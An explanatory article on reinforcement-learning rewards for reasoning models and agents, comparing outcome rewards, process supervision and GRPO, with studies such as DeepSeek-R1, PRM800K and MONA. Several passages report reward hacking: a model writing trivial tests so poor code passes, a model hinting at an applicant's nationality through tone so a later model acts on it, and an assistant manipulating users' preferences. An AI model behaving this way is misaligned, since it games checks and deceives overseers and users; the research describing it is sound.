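# Outcome rewards, process supervision and length penalties in training reasoning models and agents

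## How reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Developers now use it heavily on reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working, sometimes at great length, before they answer. They also use it on agents, which are language models that use tools to run code, search the web or edit files. In both cases, someone has to decide what to reward. The simplest rule rewards only the final result, while a more elaborate one also rewards the steps that led to it. Many developers also deduct something for length (a length penalty), because long attempts take time and money.

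### One training step

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model will therefore usually write two different solutions if it is given the same problem twice, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation.

A training step starts with a task, such as a competition mathematics problem. The model makes several complete attempts at it. Each attempt, including all the model's reasoning and (for an agent) all its actions and its tools' outputs, is a trajectory, also called a rollout or episode. A verifier then checks how each trajectory ended. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts verifiers into symbolic ones, such as answer checkers, compilers and proof checkers; learned ones, which are themselves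 models; and hybrids, which might run tests first and then use a learned model to judge style or safety. The verifier's finding becomes a number, called the reward. A reward that depends only on the final result is an outcome reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts, and the run's 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts in total. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. For mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the verifier compiled the code and ran it on a set of test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, went to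 attempts that kept their reasoning between designated tags, but neither reward depended on the quality of that reasoning.

Training then updates the model using each trajectory's advantage, a number for how much better or worse the trajectory did than some baseline. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a positive advantage makes the trajectory's tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The size of the advantage determines how much the model changes.

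Most algorithms limit how far these updates can change the model. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 attempts at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so by the last batch the model differed from the version that wrote the attempts. To limit the effect of this stale data, the algorithm computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was written. Once the ratio has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, the reward stops pushing that token's probability further. A separate term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

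### From rewards to advantages

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and uses the attempts at a task as a baseline for one another. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

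$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Comparing attempts at the same problem accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. Bista points out that a reward of 0.6 might be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on easy arithmetic.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong attempt's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If all four had failed or all four had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

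Every token of the correct attempt gets the 1.73, and every token of the wrong ones gets the −0.58. If the correct attempt made a useless substitution halfway through and then backed out of it, training makes that substitution more likely, along with everything else in the attempt. If a wrong attempt set the problem up perfectly and made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic, training also makes the perfect set-up less likely.

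Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a trajectory deserve credit or blame for its result. GRPO with an outcome reward does little of this, because it gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. Over thousands of problems, though, a sound step should appear more often in successes than in failures, so many of the wrongly directed updates cancel out. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) judges the uniform advantage crude but workable as long as trajectories are fairly short.

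Two details of the formula are in dispute, and "GRPO" in a recent paper may mean any of several variants. The first is the division by the standard deviation. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.87; if eight succeed, each has an advantage of 1. Without the division, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.5, a much smaller gap. Lambert describes the division as a bias towards problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes it, but this also weakens the signal from a rare success on a hard problem, and that may be the signal a developer wants. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also omits the division and describes this as recent practice.

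The other detail is how the objective combines the tokens. The original objective averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a token in a long attempt gets a smaller gradient than a token in a short one with the same advantage. In Lambert's toy calculation, the gradient per token is 0.25 in a four-token attempt and 0.14 in a seven-token one. Training can therefore treat long and short answers differently even when the reward ignores length.

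### What scores for single steps would change

A process reward depends on the quality of an individual intermediate step, and training with such rewards is called process supervision. In a written solution, a step is usually a line or a short passage of reasoning. The scores mostly come from a process reward model, which is trained to rate steps. Lambert notes that these models traditionally label steps as incorrect, neutral or correct, and that the label reflects whether the step is right, which is not quite the same as whether it helps solve the problem.

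*DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for process supervision. It pools the step scores of the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each token then gets the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and every later step.

This example divides each of the four earlier attempts into three steps. A process reward model gives a sound step 1 and an unsound step 0. The scores below are invented for illustration. Six of the twelve steps are sound, so the mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, and the normalized scores are +1 for a sound step and −1 for an unsound one.

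| Attempt | Final answer | Outcome reward: advantage of every token | Scores of steps 1, 2, 3 | Process reward: advantages in steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1.73 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | wrong | −0.58 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 3 | wrong | −0.58 | 1, 0, 0 | −1, −2, −1 |
| 4 | wrong | −0.58 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, −1 |

With step scores, training no longer reinforces the useless substitution in attempt 1 and now reinforces the good opening of attempt 2, as it should. But the first step of attempt 3 was also sound, and it gets −1 because the scores of the two bad steps after it are added to its own. Later scores are included because an early step is partly responsible for what follows, but as a result, even step scores don't reward each step solely on its own merits.

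Attempts 1 and 2 also have the same advantages for their first two steps, although only one of them solved the problem. With pure process rewards, the final answer affects the update only through the score of the last step. If the process reward model misjudges the steps, nothing else in the update corrects the error unless the developer also adds an outcome reward.

Like process rewards, PPO's second model can give different tokens different advantages, even when the only reward is for the outcome. In the simplest form, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the reward the second model predicted at that point. In a successful attempt, a token written when failure looked likely therefore gets a larger advantage than one written when success was almost certain. Zhang accordingly treats process reward models as one of several methods of credit assignment. But the second model's predictions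 have to be accurate at every token, and training a model to make them is hard.

### Outcome or process, sparse or dense

An outcome reward measures the final result, while a process reward measures the steps. Whether a reward is sparse or dense is a separate distinction, which depends on how much of the model's behaviour earns any signal. A sparse reward arrives rarely, typically once and only for full success, whereas a dense one also credits partial progress or single steps. People often conflate the two distinctions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, pairs process reward models with dense feedback and outcome reward models with sparse rewards. This pairing often holds in practice, but it doesn't follow from the definitions.

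The fraction of tests that a program passes is a dense outcome reward. Imagine four programs and ten tests, with the programs passing 7, 4, 4 and 1. If the reward requires all ten, every program gets 0 and there is no update. If the reward is the fraction passed, the rewards are 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the advantages come out at about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Now there is something to learn from. Yet the reward still depends only on what the finished program does, and every token of the best program still gets the same 1.41. The extra density helps to rank the attempts against each other. It does nothing for credit assignment within an attempt. (The opposite combination is possible too: a reviewer who checks one step of a long attempt and skips the rest hands out a sparse process reward.)

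In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the denser reward improves training. They trained three small models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems, once with a reward for passing all tests and once with the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and kept everything else the same. The fraction-based reward was denser. Excluding groups in which every attempt scored the same, 47.2% of attempts received a value strictly between 0 and 1.

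Rewarding a model for the fraction of tests its code passed did not make it better at programming than rewarding it only when all tests passed. In the main comparison, the model with the fraction reward improved faster at first, but by the end it solved 40.9% of test problems in one attempt, against 40.6% with the all-tests reward. Its pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, was lower, at 55.6% against 57.6%. Another model did worse on both measures with the fraction reward. Weighting hard tests more heavily did not help, and neither did starting with the fraction reward and switching to the all-tests reward a third of the way through training.

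Li and colleagues attribute this to the fraction of tests passed being a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. A brute-force shortcut can pass most of the tests even though it can't be developed into a correct solution, while a nearly correct program can fail most of them because of one small mistake. When no attempt in a group passes every test, the training updates from the partial successes point in different directions and tend to cancel out. The experiment covers small models and short programming problems, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer problems. Neither reward in the experiment scored individual steps, so the result isn't evidence against process rewards, even though one of the rewards was dense.

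### When the trajectory is an agentic episode

Everything so far fits a model that reads one problem and writes one answer. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older kind of training as a decision problem with a single step: one prompt, one response, and the episode is over. An agent's episode goes back and forth. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as a sequence

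$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is something the model writes, such as a tool call or the final response, and each later $o_t$ is what comes back from the environment: a search result, an error message, the contents of a file. One output of the model together with the reply to it is a turn, and for agents "step" usually means a turn. In this formulation the reward goes to the last token that the model writes, and every earlier token has a reward of zero.

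Agentic episodes are much longer than single answers. Zhang puts a single answer at 500 tokens for school-level arithmetic problems and more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agentic episodes have 10 to 100 turns or more and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up, agents repairing real software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Credit assignment then requires working out which turn mattered and which tokens within it did. Researchers disagree about whether one final reward provides enough signal to learn from in episodes this long.

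The agent also sees only the parts of a website or code base that its tools have returned so far. The same action can produce different responses at different times, so luck affects the result more than it does when a model solves an algebra problem without tools.

Tool replies need special handling in the update because the model did not write them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, requires a mask that removes every token from a tool or the environment before the algorithm computes the update. Without the mask, a good result would train the model to imitate tool output, such as search results.

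A long episode can exceed the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. *WebCoder* (2026), which describes the training of an agent for building websites, therefore shortens long tool outputs, collapses tool results and replaces parts of the history with summaries. This turns the episode from one continuous text into a tree of partly rewritten conversations, and the training code must count a token that appears in several branches only once. A branch that exceeds the training budget of 65,536 tokens keeps only its most recent tokens. Each episode still contributes a single final reward to the comparison with its group, however often its history changes.

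## The case for supervising the steps

When a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. A reviewer who marks step 7 as the first mistake also shows that steps 1 to 6 were sound, so training doesn't have to penalize them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that if reviewers stop at the first mistake, outcome and step feedback both indicate that every step of a correct solution is fine. The advantage of step feedback therefore comes entirely from failed attempts, and on hard problems most attempts fail.

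Outcome rewards also fail to penalize bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained on final answers. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12, which is correct. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks despite the false statement.

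Process supervision may also be safer. Training on outcomes favours whatever strategy scores well, including strategies that no human could understand or would accept. If an overseer has to approve each step, the model mostly learns methods that make sense to the overseer. This could matter a great deal for a system that runs a company's finances, though it matters little for school mathematics.

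### Grade-school problems

Most of the early evidence comes from mathematics and from models that are now old. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. For the outcome-based version, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated this for several rounds. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate solutions written by people, without scoring its individual steps.

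The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. For reasoning error, annotators read 200 solutions per model, all with correct final answers, and counted those with at least one wrong step. Some versions in the table used a grader, a second model trained to score solutions, to choose among the 96 candidates. Versions without a grader used the most common answer.

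| How the solver learned | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| By imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From final answers | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| By imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| By imitating human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
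| From an outcome-trained grader's scores | Outcome-trained grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two approaches got nearly the same number of answers right, but the model trained on final answers reached many more of them through faulty reasoning (19.8% versus 11.4%). These reasoning figures are noisy. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both annotators flag it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one annotator is enough.

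Sound reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the models could decline the 30% of questions on which their graders were least confident, the error rate of the imitation-trained model with a step-trained grader fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a factor of five. The error rate of the model trained on final answers fell by about a factor of three.

The last row of the table complicates the case for step labels. That row's grader was trained only on final answers, yet training the solver on its scores reduced reasoning error to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues found that the grader's scores for individual steps agreed with human judgments of those steps 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time. They think the grader learned to check steps because recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working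 out the answer itself. They warn that this may be special to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely helps to reach the right answer. Manipulating a user, by contrast, may well raise the satisfaction the user reports.

At this level of difficulty, process supervision improved the model's reasoning but barely increased the number of correct answers. It also required more human-written text. Worked solutions ran to hundreds of tokens per question, while the outcome-based model needed only a final answer of one to four tokens.

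### Graders trained on 800,000 step labels

About six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human feedback and harder problems, taken from the MATH collection of competition mathematics. They paid people to read solutions and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that their current grader rated highly despite a wrong final answer, so that labellers wouldn't spend their time on obvious errors.

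They then trained one grader on the step labels and another on final answers. The step-trained grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies those probabilities to score the solution, so ten steps at 98% each give a score of about 82%. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each grader picked the solution it rated highest for each problem. The step-trained grader's picks were correct on 78.2% of problems, against 72.4% for the outcome-trained grader and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The gap between the graders widened as the number of solutions per problem grew.

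The graders in this experiment only selected among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show that process supervision trains better reasoners, though it is often cited as showing this. Using a grader as a reward is a harder test of it, because training moves the solver towards solutions that the grader overrates.

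The comparison of graders was also uneven because their training data differed. The outcome-trained grader learned from about ten times as much data, but its solutions were chosen at random, while the step-trained grader learned from solutions chosen because earlier versions were likely to misjudge them. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained grader replaced the human labellers. They trained small graders on the same solutions with three kinds of label: the large grader's rating of each step, its rating of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer alone. Step labels produced the best results at every dataset size, from one to 200 solutions per problem, and whole-solution ratings did better than final-answer checks.

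This result separates two benefits that the main experiment combined. The large grader can reject a solution that reached the right answer by luck, which the final-answer check cannot do, so the difference in results between those two kinds of label mostly reflects the harm done by lucky solutions. Step labels improve results further because they show where the mistake is. The step-trained grader also did better on 234 questions from recent calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics exams, where 72.9% of the solutions it picked were right, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained grader.

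### Keeping to methods that people understand

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organization Ought, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that the main reason to prefer process supervision, ahead of better accuracy, is that many important tasks have no outcome developers can use for training. The effects of a policy, for example, might take thirty years to appear, which is too long to wait for a reward. In such cases people trust a result because they trust the process that produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

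Where outcomes are available, a capable system may learn to game them. Any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want, and if corrupting the measurement is easier than doing the work, strong enough optimization will eventually produce a system that corrupts it. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a system that advises a business. A developer could train it on returns, so that it learns to make whatever decisions look good in hindsight, or train it to propose decisions that a careful supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges to be good beforehand.

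Uesato and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an assistant that serves the same users for a long time. If its reward is the users' overall satisfaction, it can increase that reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, on its own merits, the assistant might still change their preferences. But the later change no longer adds to the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't select for such actions.

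The weak point of this case is competition from systems trained end to end. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by optimizing the whole system for it, and that vision and language research had already moved from structured systems to end-to-end training. They hoped that an advanced process-based system might include a part that rejected changes that made the system harder to understand. A commenter on the post replied that the system's maintainers would have little reason to include such a part when under pressure to improve results. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a reward that ignored the quality of the reasoning, which is the sort of development that Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to prevent.

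### Optimizing one step at a time

Scoring every step doesn't remove the incentive to game the result if later scores still count towards earlier steps, as they do in the process version of GRPO. An early step that sets up a later cheat then earns credit for the cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For the action at step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA maximize the expected value of different sums:

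$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a factor that can give later rewards less weight. MONA drops the later rewards, keeps the immediate reward $r^I_i$, and adds $r^A_i$, an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful when the model takes it.

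In their main experiment, the researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Then it wrote the program, and the reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed. For one problem in the dataset, the program must decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. A model could cheat by writing ten tests that all use triangles with two equal sides. Every test would be correct, and a program that always answers "true" would pass them all.

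With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat in this way. It wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version earned less measured reward and wrote programs that did much better on the good tests. Both versions were scored in the same way. They differed only in that MONA didn't count the reward for the program towards the update for the tests, so the model gained nothing by making the tests easy.

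The set-up was artificial. The model could already program well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to give training something to improve. Each episode also had only two steps. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so a model could still read the tests and write a program that looks up the expected outputs.

The lower measured reward didn't matter in this experiment, because the extra reward came from cheating. But when the reward is accurate, ignoring later rewards can keep a program from learning good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least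 as well as an expert if the approval accurately estimates how well the expert would do from the resulting position, so it can go beyond imitation. But they expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the models of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct those models' cheating. They presented it as preparation for systems whose cheating people could no longer detect.

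### Where the step labels come from

Process supervision requires someone or something that can judge each step. Human annotators are expensive, and they disagree. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake in each solution, and still removed about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous. Judges also have to understand the task. A developer can reward a chip design for using little power without knowing how to design chips, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

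One way to avoid human labels is to test a partial solution by finishing it many times. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this to label steps without annotators. A model continues the solution from step $t$ several times, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer:

$$c_t = \frac{\text{correct continuations from step } t}{\text{all continuations from step } t}$$

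If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. Doing this at every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it by searching only for the first error. The search starts in the middle of the solution. If no continuation from there succeeds, the first error is very likely in the first half, so the search tests the middle of that half next; otherwise it moves to the second half. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of continuations instead of 16.

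However, this score measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is right. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, which then gets a high score, while a weak one may fail after a correct step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compares graders on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which they must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels scored 28.9, while one of the same size trained on Lightman's human labels scored 56.5. Their scores were close on grade-school problems, at 62.5 and 68.2, but far apart on olympiad problems, at 13.7 and 50.7. The training solutions differed as well as the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

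Labels from continuations also undermine the safety argument, because they're outcome measurements in another form. Farquhar and colleagues rule them out as a source of approval for this reason, and an experiment with loan applications supports their position. A model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. It could earn a higher reward by using nationality. Even though training optimized only one step ahead, the cheating returned when the researchers based approval of the rewrite on the decision a frozen model went on to make. The trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewrite, and the frozen model acted on the hint.

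Another approach needs less compute because it uses no continuations and learns to judge steps from outcome labels alone. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. Their grader estimates the probability $p_t$ that the solution up to step $t$ contains an error. To train it, they combine these probabilities into one for the whole solution and compare that with whether the final answer was wrong.

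The obvious way to combine them is to take the largest, but when the researchers tried this, the grader produced meaningful scores only at the last step. The last partial solution is the complete solution, so judging it is enough to predict the outcome, and the grader had no need to look earlier. They replaced the maximum with a weighted sum:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

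Steps with higher error probabilities get more weight, but every step gets some. Lowering $\alpha$ shifts more of the weight to the steps most likely to be wrong. For a four-step solution with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9. The weighted sum is about 0.65 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.89 with $\alpha = 0.2$.

Jia and colleagues trained this grader on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions after removing the step labels. With a 7-billion-parameter model it scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while the same model trained with the step labels scored 27.8, so the labels from continuations were worse than no step labels. With a 3-billion-parameter model the scores were 37.6 and 21.8. The method still trails graders trained on human labels. It is weakest on solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which are the ones that motivate process supervision,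 because their outcome labels train the grader to treat every step as sound.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* gets much better results by having the grader reason in writing. A language model reasons through a solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Because GRPO credits the whole response, training reinforces careful checking whenever it leads to a correct verdict. After training on only 3,200 solutions labelled as right or wrong, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 with no special training for the task.

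The written reasoning was essential. In a comparison with a related 4-billion-parameter model, training raised the score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned first, but by only 0.7 when it gave just labels. But one older model's verdicts kept improving while its ability to find the faulty step peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned to tell that a solution was wrong without working out where.

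On agent tasks, such as searching the web or handling customer requests with tools, the same training helped less. The 4-billion-parameter model found the first error in 49.1% of trajectories, up from 43.7%, and one of the other models got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* attributes the difference to how agents fail. A wrong answer in mathematics nearly always comes from an invalid line, but an agent may fail because it never ran a search it needed or stopped with too little evidence. In those cases there may be no single bad step for the judge to find.

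## The case for rewarding only the outcome

A developer who rewards only the outcome doesn't have to find the faulty step. A program that checks final results needs a known answer or a set of tests for each task, but it is cheap to run. Examples of good work cost far more. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of agents, *Beyond Pipelines*, that people can easily label the objects in a photograph, but recording every plan, search and revision behind a research report for a model to imitate is prohibitively expensive and often infeasible.

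Supporters also trust a rule-based check more than a learned grader, because training moves a model towards whatever a learned grader overrates, which may include confident prose. Such prose has no effect on a program that compares two numbers.

The most ambitious argument is that developers don't have to know the best way to do a task. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's report, argue that imitating human solutions limits a model to what those solutions contain and keeps it from exploring better methods that people wouldn't use. *DeepSeek-R1* also notes that human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking behind them, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at either. On this view, requiring human approval for each step would rule out strategies like AlphaGo's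 surprising move.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known test of these arguments. The company started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Developers normally fine-tune such a model on example solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It prompted the model only to reason first and then answer, and rewarded it only for the result and the format.

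DeepSeek's collection of reasoning problems for this kind of training included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A program could check every answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The multiple-choice questions show a weakness of the approach. They have four to eight options, so a random guess earns full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time, whatever reasoning came before it.

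Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. The gains were largest on hard problems. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in the MATH collection rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. The run took about 198 hours on 512 processors. DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

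The model's responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length after 8,200 steps, both length and accuracy jumped, so the old limit had apparently been limiting the model's performance. The choice of algorithm may also have helped responses grow. PPO, as developers usually apply it to language models, deducts a small amount from the reward at every token for drifting from a reference model. These deductions add up over a long response and may discourage length. GRPO keeps the penalty for drift separate from the reward.

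Some of the added text was checking and backtracking. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that their total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. While solving one equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek had neither asked for this behaviour nor rewarded it directly. However, word counts are rough evidence of reflection, because the list also includes "but" and "however", longer responses contain more words of every kind, and a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake.

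The result depended heavily on the base model. DeepSeek first tried this training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses became repetitive as they got longer, but no more accurate. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve.

The base model had also seen a good deal of worked reasoning in pre-training, including some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before the first reasoning models, in a similar way. It reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so R1-Zero's gains can't all come from copying earlier reasoning models. But Qwen2-Math-7B had presumably seen plenty of human reasoning, and researchers still disagree about whether outcome rewards create strategies or make existing ones more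 common.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek's main model, R1, is a less pure test of outcome rewards. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning, and added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language. The language reward, which depends on the reasoning and not the result, slightly lowered coding performance in a test on a smaller model and left mathematics about the same. DeepSeek also trained R1 on general requests, using learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

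| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate on general requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero beat R1 on the olympiad and science questions, which fits the idea that human patterns of reasoning hold a model back. But the two models' training differed in too many ways for the comparison to settle this. R1 was much better at general requests, which R1-Zero's training had not covered.

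### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

DeepSeek also tried process reward models while developing R1. It found them good at choosing among finished responses, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, their benefits didn't justify the extra computation. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons but no figures, so outsiders can't tell how good the reward models were. The paper also cautions that the failure doesn't show that process reward models can't work.

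One reason to reward only the outcome is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A school algebra solution divides into lines, but long responses like R1-Zero's contain abandoned attempts and corrections. If a model makes a mistake and fixes it three paragraphs later, it is unclear whether the mistake was a bad step or part of a good search. Better graders don't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to decide what they should score. The difficulty matters less for agents, whose turns provide natural boundaries, although one turn can contain a lot of reasoning.

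DeepSeek also found it hard to determine whether a step is correct. Models might not label steps well enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek had a similar problem with a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, in which a second model scored partial responses and guided what to write next. It struggled to make that second model accurate enough for the main model to keep improving.

DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to judge depends more than its other objections on how good graders were in 2025. By September 2026, the small judge in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* could reliably find errors in mathematical solutions. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models judged their own work in mathematics and programming better when they examined the steps than when they considered only the outcome.

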